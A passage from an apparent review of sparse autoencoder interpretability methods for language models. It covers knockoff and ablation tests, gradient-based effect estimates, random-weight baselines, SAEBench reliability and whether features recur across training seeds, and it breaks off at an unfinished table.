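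On the same GPT-2 data, Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found no features. This may be weaker evidence for ablation than it seems, because the knockoff filter may have been unable to select as few as six features. With a target false discovery rate of 0.05, knockoff+ selects either at least 20 variables or none. Khera's abstract doesn't specify the target for the knockoff comparison or whether it used knockoff+ or the original rule, so it is unclear whether this minimum explains the empty result. The Gaussian fit could also be the cause, since SAE features are mostly zero.

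The two methods also test different things. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about an outcome once the other 88 are known. Suppose two features both record the repeated name, and GPT-2 uses both. Neither adds information once the other is known, so both are null for the knockoff filter, but removing either could harm the model's performance. Conversely, a feature that indicates which prompts are difficult, but that later layers don't use, would help predict the model's mistakes even though removing it would change nothing. Even perfect versions of the two methods could therefore select different features, so six against none is not a fair measure of which works better.

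### Why association is a poor guide to intervention

A purely observational study of the same task produced many more findings. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts, of which it answered 79.7 percent correctly. They then compared the activity of 24,576 features in layer 8 on the correct and incorrect answers. For 146 features, the difference was significant after a Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. This establishes with some confidence that the features are associated with failure, but not that they cause it, since a feature might only respond to a kind of prompt that GPT-2 small often gets wrong.

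More data of this kind would not settle the matter, because a theorem by Guo and colleagues shows that observed prompts alone cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention. In one of their examples, two numbers inside a network are equal on every prompt, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first number gives a perfect fit with a slope of 1, yet changing the first number has no effect. A network that used only the first number would produce the same records.

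Researchers who have the model's weights can look inside instead. The gradient $\nabla_\tau F$ describes how a small change in the activations at token position $\tau$ would change an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Ablating feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(\tau)\,d_i$ at every position, so the predicted effect on one prompt is

$$-\sum_\tau f_i(\tau)\; d_i^\top \nabla_\tau F$$

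One backward pass gives all the gradients for a prompt, which work for every candidate feature. The prediction is exact only for very small changes, but it still gave the right direction for most full ablations (the earlier figures of 91 to 97 percent).

The regression on a feature's activation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. If a feature was never active there, the regression predicted an effect of exactly zero. Guo and colleagues counted this as a wrong direction, so the score is not quite comparable to guessing with a fair coin. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable predicted effect according to the gradient but practically none according to the regression. Most of these features were active only at earlier positions.

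The effect sizes also differed greatly. Guo and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the effect of adding a feature's direction at the last token, where position could not explain the gap. The estimate was typically only 3 to 5 percent of what the regression coefficient implied. Small steering experiments agreed closely with the gradient, but for most features the results no longer matched it when the researchers pushed the feature to five times its highest observed activation.

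Guo and colleagues also used each score to pick up to ten features per task and removed them together on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the set chosen by gradients had a larger effect than the sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. They designed this comparison after seeing their overall results, and gradients had an advantage because they approximate the quantity being measured. Still, it seems sound to use gradients to narrow thousands of features down to a few dozen on one set of prompts, then ablate those on another set and apply e-BH.

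They criticize Khera's approach because it validates features only by ablation and leaves the gradient-based effect untested. This does little to weaken the claim that removing a feature harms the model, since actually removing the feature is better evidence than predicting what removal would do. The criticism matters more for using the six features to steer the model, which Khera's test does not cover.

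### Strong associations that ablation supports less than half the time

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* estimates how often a strong association has a matching effect, using SAEs trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The SAEs used TopK with 32 active features per token and had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

The researchers first linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature passed this enrichment test if that token was more than four times as common as usual. To check the test, they tried it on four kinds of fake feature at each of the four layers: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy imitation of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16. The researchers acknowledge that these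 were easy cases, because even the noisy imitation had lost most of the original's enrichment.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and removed each one while the model read new text. A feature linked to a certain token should matter more for predicting that token than for predicting others. They measured this with

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

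where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where the linked token comes next and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase everywhere else. Ablation supported the link if $S$ was above 1.96 and the loss on the linked token had risen. The same test on control features, which were active about as often and as strongly but had a different linked token, showed how often an unrelated feature would pass.

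Of the 600 selected features, 191 had linked tokens that were too rare in the new text, and four had no suitable control. The other 405 gave these results:

| Model and layer | Features tested | Share supported | Share of controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
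| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall difference is 0.29 to 0.58. Strongly enriched features are therefore far more likely to have a specific effect than other equally active features. But ablation failed to support the link for more than half of even the most enriched features.

The controls also allow a rough estimate of how many supported links are false. If misleading features pass as rarely as controls do, about 2 of the 405 would pass by mistake. About 182 passed, which suggests that around 1 percent of the supported links are false. This reasoning resembles the knockoff filter's but lacks its guarantee, because nobody has shown that misleading features and controls are equally likely to pass.

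The ablation test may have missed real effects among the 55 percent of features without support. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions chosen by gradient to affect the linked token. The test detected 90 percent of these directions in Pythia-160M, but it may miss more than 10 percent of real features, whose effects could be weaker than those of directions chosen for their influence. In Pythia-410M, removing the chosen directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the check could not validate the test there. In Pythia-160M alone, ablation supported 40 percent of the enriched features and none of the controls.

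The researchers found support for considerably more features, 65 percent, when they activated them where they would normally be inactive. At least one of the two interventions supported 70 percent, so ablation alone would have missed an effect in about a quarter of the features.

### How an ablation can mislead

An ablation can fail because other parts of the model carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Removing such a feature should lower the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing these features lowered the score significantly more than removing controls of similar strength.

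These group comparisons do not show that each feature matters. Removal changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58 percent of the features for numbers, but for only 13 percent of the features for ordinary nouns.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the activations still pointed towards the word after the removal. They applied the model's output matrix directly to the activations at the same layer and checked the word's rank among all possible tokens. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of features in SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, and for 62 to 71 percent in Gemma 2 with the GemmaScope collection. They describe a high percentage as other features compensating for the loss. No later layer had run at this point, so the rest of the activation must already have pointed towards the word.

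Later layers may also compensate for a removed feature. Suppose either of two features is enough for GPT-2 to find the right name. Removing one has no effect because the model uses the other, so researchers who test only single features would classify both as null. Removing both would show that they matter. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in stability selection and knockoffs, and here too researchers can test groups of features as well as single ones. The number of possible groups grows quickly, though, so they need other evidence to decide which to test.

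A feature can also fail an ablation test because it is never active on the relevant inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this with a small artificial network that had to represent 32 known factors in 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and placed some in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A good SAE learned one feature for both members of such a pair. Because an SAE feature cannot have a negative activation, it became active for one member and stayed at zero for the other. Ablating the feature therefore had no effect on the second member, even though the cosine between their directions was above 0.999 in absolute value. Pushing the activations opposite to the feature's direction did produce the second member, with very little effect on the other factors.

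Bal states in the abstract that up to 77 percent of well-matched features in a poor SAE never became active for the factor they matched. This overstates the result, because the figure comes from 17 of 22 pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 cosine cutoff for a good match. In a more carefully controlled repeat, 3 of 18 well-matched features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one never became active for their factor. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a matching feature, even with a looser cutoff of 0.5, and one of those 7 features was never active for its concept.

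Ablation can also make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose a model always represents "dog" together with "animal". Removing "animal" but leaving "dog" creates a combination that no ordinary text produces. If the output then gets worse, the model may depend on "animal", or the combination may have disrupted it in some other way. Replacing the feature's activation with its average instead of zero can make the change less extreme. Comparing the result with the effect of removing matched control features also helps, because removing those disturbs the model too.

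Guo and colleagues found that, for a typical steering intervention, nearly all of the change in activations lay outside the space spanned by differences between the activations observed on their prompts. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences can span at most ten dimensions, so almost any change would fall outside that space. The result therefore does not show that such activations would never occur in ordinary use.

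The result of an ablation depends on the prompts and on what replaces the feature. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) therefore requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions an average effect refers to. They then get a confidence interval that remains valid however often they check the results. The interval also shows how large the effect is, which answers the worry about tiny but consistent effects. Asiaee applied the method to proposed circuits for the same indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Some apparent differences between circuit-finding methods lacked statistical support, and the results were sensitive to the choice of interventions.

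## Features found in networks with random weights

Knockoffs and ablation test features in a trained language model. A more drastic check is to replace the model's weights with random ones, which removes everything it has learned, and repeat the whole analysis. If the SAE's features look just as good, then how good a feature looks is poor evidence that it reflects learned computation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. The second had every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. The third also used this noise but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at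 the model's input. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

They trained TopK SAEs on all these versions, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as dimensions. For each of 100 random features from each SAE, a large language model explained in writing what activates it. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether tokens marked in other texts activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

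In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues list 16 randomly sampled features from the trained version, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99 and an average of 0.85. Four control features from layers 0 and 4 scored between 0.46 and 0.57. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data did not change the overall pattern.

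### What a random network passes on

The average scores hide a difference in the features themselves. Many features from the random models respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark", which makes them easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in the texts that activate it most. The entropy is near zero if one token accounts for almost everything. It rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations. One such feature, in layer 16, responds to numbers used as identifiers in addresses and formal documents, and its explanation scored 0.96.

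Single-token features can survive random weights because a random network still processes the same token in a consistent way. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries and the columns of $D$ are directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse factors $z$ are the same, so an SAE may still find them. The control supports this explanation, since scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings.

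A feature found in both a trained and a random network may therefore be real structure in the text that training did not create. This is a good defense of single-token features, and the trained model may well use them, as the ablations by Cho and colleagues suggest. Finding similar features in a random network would not undermine that evidence. It only means that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that an SAE has uncovered learned computation, which is all that Heap and colleagues claim.

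However, the reply doesn't cover every feature in a random network. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks made even structureless Gaussian inputs look sparser, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's architecture. Gerasimov and colleagues found high interpretability scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2, although the features did not reappear across seeds.

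### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs.

The null hypothesis is that the finding arose from random computation. To test it, the researcher chooses a measure of success $T$, such as a classifier's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then draws $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, repeats the entire analysis on each, and calculates

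$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's result and $T_b$ that of random network $b$. If the trained network were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ results, so a small p-value would be rare. The smallest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

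The researchers tried the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. One probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The significance level was 5 percent, so at least five of the random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. This is likely because averaging a random network's activations over a review still preserves information about which words the review contains. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

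For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks here kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. The embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variation on their own and about 38 percent after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the improvement as slight.

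The test is harder to use on SAE features because an individual feature has no counterpart in a random network. One solution is to compare the feature's score with the highest score of any feature in each random network. If it beats the highest score in all of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, which already accounts for the search through thousands of features. But each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per SAE for their own training runs, and at that rate, training 20 SAEs would occupy one processor for ten days.

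### One synthetic variable or no learning at all

A knockoff removes much less than a random network does, because it leaves the language model, the SAE and all other features unchanged. Its null hypothesis concerns only what one feature adds to the others. A random network removes all learned computation, and the null hypothesis concerns the result of the whole analysis.

An SAE trained on a Pythia model with random weights might have a feature for the word "terrible". The feature helps predict the sentiment of a review, so the knockoff filter would be right to select it. But finding the same feature in a trained Pythia would not be evidence that the model had learned anything. Conversely, a feature for sarcasm that no random network would produce could still be null for the knockoff filter if the SAE has a near-duplicate of it.

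Meeting the FDR target in Enkhbayar's sentiment study does not show that training produced the 129 selected features. Repeating the study on a randomly initialized Pythia-70M would help test this. If the filter selected about as many features in that network, much of the original list might only reflect which words appear in the reviews.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their "frozen decoder" has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual. Their "frozen encoder" has fixed random weights, so training can change only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. In their "soft-frozen decoder", each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

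They compared these SAEs on three measures besides interpretability. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature predicts a label, with 0.5 for guessing. For the editing score, they replace some feature activations for one word with those for another, so that the model might place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2, with an L0 of 160:

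| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across several models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines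 are as good as trained SAEs.

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Most directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to $r$, so training can give the feature a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction, compared with about 0.02 typically between two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given true direction. This is correct, but the decoder can learn a useful direction without matching it exactly. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but even this limit allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a useful direction.

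Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In Llama 3, trained SAEs scored about 0.53, while one frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. Similar scores in that model may therefore mean only that none of the edits worked well.

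### How much the scores can be trusted

A completely random SAE does worse than these partly trained baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the widely used test suite SAEBench, Chanin compared a published SAE for Gemma 2 with two damaged versions. One had the same encoder but a shuffled decoder, so every feature had the wrong direction. The other had entirely random weights but the same L0 as the published SAE.

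| Score | Published SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random SAE scored clearly lower on all three, and on three other benchmarks in the suite, but its probing accuracy of 0.744 could be mistaken for a sign of modest quality. Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores because they depend only on when features are active. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen decoder did well on probing, since its encoder was fully trained.

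Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, varying only the benchmark's random choices. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. This threshold is 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for editing. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 lowers the probing threshold to 0.004.

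By this standard, a single run could not reliably detect the 0.029 probing gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. The interpretability threshold assumes a sample of 1,000 features, but Korznikov and colleagues used 200. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the threshold for their sample would be roughly 0.035, so their interpretability gap of 0.03 could also be noise.

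Two benchmarks have problems that repeated runs cannot fix. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting a profession. On synthetic data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one category harms that category's classifier more than the other classifiers. At the usual setting, its score had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. With 500 features deleted, scores on both benchmarks fell as SAE training went on. Probing with one feature did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the label depended on a single true factor that the SAE had room to learn. Chanin could not check interpretability or editing in this way because both require real language.

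Similar SAEs are hard to tell apart even with sound benchmarks. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and found that only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably. On SAEBench's original single-feature probing test, a different variant scored best for each seed.

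## Whether a feature returns when the autoencoder is retrained from another seed

The seed affects both which features an SAE learns and how it scores on benchmarks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and read the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent.

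Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between retrained SAEs and want researchers to publish such a score for every new SAE design. The two groups measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

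### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

The numbering of features is arbitrary, so any comparison of two SAEs has to begin by pairing their features. The simplest way is to give each feature its nearest neighbor in the other SAE, but then several features can end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose features A and B of one SAE have these cosines with features C and D of another:

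| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A and B are both closest to C. Pairing A with C leaves B with D and gives a total of 1.20, so the algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, which gives 1.65. This rarely matters in real SAEs, because the algorithm still pairs most features with their nearest neighbor.

Each feature also has an encoder direction, which determines which inputs activate it. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This rule is stricter than that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare only decoder directions.

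Most pairs were either very similar or hardly similar, so the results are not very sensitive to the exact cutoff. The features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could tell with 86.5 percent accuracy which texts activate the feature. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, but it shows that a single training run can miss an interpretable feature. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

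### A mean score and a count

Song and colleagues call their measure the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $n$ decoder directions each, $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is therefore the average cosine after the best pairing, with opposite directions counted as equal. A perfect score is 1. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M would score roughly 0.15.

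The mean cosine can be high even when most pairs fall below the cutoff, because near misses still raise it. If 40 percent of pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.68, the mean is 0.79, but only 40 percent pass a cutoff of 0.7. More generally, if a share $s$ of the pairs passes, the mean can be at most $s + 0.7(1 - s)$, so a mean of 0.80 guarantees only that at least a third of the pairs pass.

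The SAEs that Song and colleagues trained do better than this minimum. In one comparison, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. If the mean for these two SAEs was also 0.80, the published counts imply that at least 48 percent of the pairs were above 0.7.

Requiring encoder directions to match too can lower a count much further. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both criteria to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48 percent of the features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7 percent met Paulo and Belrose's full definition.

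Song and colleagues' SAEs also had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's and were trained on activations from a different part of Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical value.

The mean also averages over large differences between common and rare features. The 33 most active features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while the 127 least active, which appeared at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. Song and colleagues warn that relying on consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare but important features, such as those for languages with little training text.

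### Should consistency be a standard requirement?

Consistency is worth reporting for a practical reason. Interpreting thousands of features is a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the results on a new SAE only if its features match the old ones. Features with a high cosine similarity seem to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model explain the two features in each pair separately, then rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and those below 0.113 averaged 1.71.

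However, features can be right even when the score is low. In one simulation with 80 true directions, an SAE with 160 features matched those directions with a score of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Because the SAE has more features than it needs, each run can represent the same direction in slightly different ways. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not show that the model uses the features. They also accept that someone with a single applied project may have better uses for the computing time than training a second SAE.

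Their theoretical argument identifies conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. It relies on the spark condition, which states that no vector can be written in two different ways using at most $k$ features. The directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ violate it for $k = 2$, because $(1, 1)$ is both the third direction and the sum of the first two.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer. For a dictionary of $d$ features, there is a set of

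$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

sparse activation patterns with the following property. If the data contain these patterns, and two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition both reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ features at a time, the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scaling of their directions. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features by design. It must also reconstruct the data with practically no error, and its encoder must return the original activations when given the vector that the decoder built from them. Researchers can measure both of these, but they cannot check whether the data contain the required patterns.

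For 16,384 features and $k = 20$, the theorem requires about $10^{133}$ patterns, but Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for real SAEs, and they describe their score of 0.80 only as evidence of approximate consistency.

Consistency may still be possible with far less data than the theorem requires. In a test with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and $k = 3$, the formula requires 940,800 patterns, but a TopK SAE matched the true directions with a score of 0.97 using 50,000 data points. A ReLU SAE scored 0.63, which is poor because random directions in so few dimensions would score above 0.5.

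### Conflicting results for ReLU and TopK

On real activations, it is unclear whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that, on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity level. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK had the highest consistency scores of seven designs.

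Dead features, which are never active, may explain part of the conflict. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose themselves suggested this. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so little in training pushes it towards the same direction in two runs. In Song and colleagues' results, many of the ReLU SAE's rarely active features matched poorly and lowered its mean. A comparison that left out such features might favor ReLU.

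Gerasimov and colleagues found JumpReLU more stable than TopK and suggest that its sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. For now, a claim that one design is more consistent than another holds only for the model, settings and counting method used in the comparison.

### Penalizing large weights

Several groups have changed the training to make features more consistent. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights (L2 regularization) and tested it with TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds. Among features still alive after training, the share that met the strict definition rose from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent.

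The number of shared features rose much less than the percentage, because the penalty also eliminated about 90 percent of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features at $k = 40$. Thirty-five percent of those were shared, or about 600, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones.

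They also report that the share of steering attempts that changed the text in the expected way rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. But these figures include only features for which a language model produced a valid explanation, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of 300 from the penalized SAE. If attempts with the other 115 features counted as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate would be 8 percent, and most of the improvement would disappear.

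### Starting every run from the same place

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restricted where the decoder directions can go. They first grouped the activations into clusters and stored the average of each cluster as a row of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ has nonnegative entries that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows small deviations. Each decoder direction is therefore close to a weighted average of real activations. On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for an ordinary ReLU SAE. The reconstruction was almost as good as TopK's.

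Brzozowski and Chung found a problem with this comparison. The archetypal SAEs all used the same $C$, and $W$ started as the identity matrix, so every run began with the same dictionary. The TopK SAEs started from different random dictionaries. The archetypal SAEs could therefore have scored high just because they had not moved far from their common starting point.

To test this, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster averages. The table shows the average distance between matched features (1 minus the cosine), so lower values mean more similar dictionaries:

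| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same start, TopK was more consistent than the archetypal SAE, so the improvement did not require the restriction on $D$. In Pythia-160M, the restriction also reduced the explained variance to 0.758, compared with 0.914 for TopK with the same start.

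They also trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts. These became more alike during training, but more slowly than TopK SAEs did. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbor was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the TopK SAEs.

The experiments were small. The DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits, the language test covered one layer, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings. Still, the experiments show that a fair comparison has to vary the starting dictionary. Starting runs from the same dictionary helps reproduce features, but agreement between such runs is weak evidence that the data determine the features.

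The same problem can arise by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the widely used GemmaScope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this helped another group find matching features in neighboring layers of Gemma 2.

Cosines can also be misleading if the activations have a large mean. All directions near that mean then have high cosines with each other, even if they differ in ways that matter. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different cluster means was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation first.

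### Linking or replacing the encoder

Other methods change the encoder. *Aligned Training*, by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This keeps the two directions from drifting apart and adds no setting to tune. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2, dictionaries trained from different seeds were more similar throughout training than with the usual method. Aligned Training also nearly eliminated dead features, so the improvement did not come from using fewer features.

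Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all activations in a single step, which is fast but imprecise. In one of their synthetic tests, a ReLU SAE found the true directions almost perfectly (average cosine similarity 0.98), but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary but searching for the best sparse activations for each input raised the correlation to 0.975. The search didn't help when the dictionary was badly wrong.

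The method, ConSDL, carries out this search throughout training, so every update to the dictionary uses more accurate activations. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6 percent more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its activations were 35.9 percent more consistent.

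The synthetic tests also support using consistency as a sign of correctness. Across methods and settings, the consistency of the dictionaries correlated at 0.90 with how well they matched the true directions. This correlation was measured on whole dictionaries, so it does not show that a particular recurring feature is real. The data also had independent random directions, which are simpler than anything a language model is likely to contain.

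### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can have the same decoder direction but be active on different inputs, in which case removing one would affect the model differently from removing the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image models that divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a token.

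Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each, and used the Hungarian algorithm to match them with features in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed the first feature of each pair, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, and did the same for its match to get $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

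where the sums run over images that Li had not used for training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
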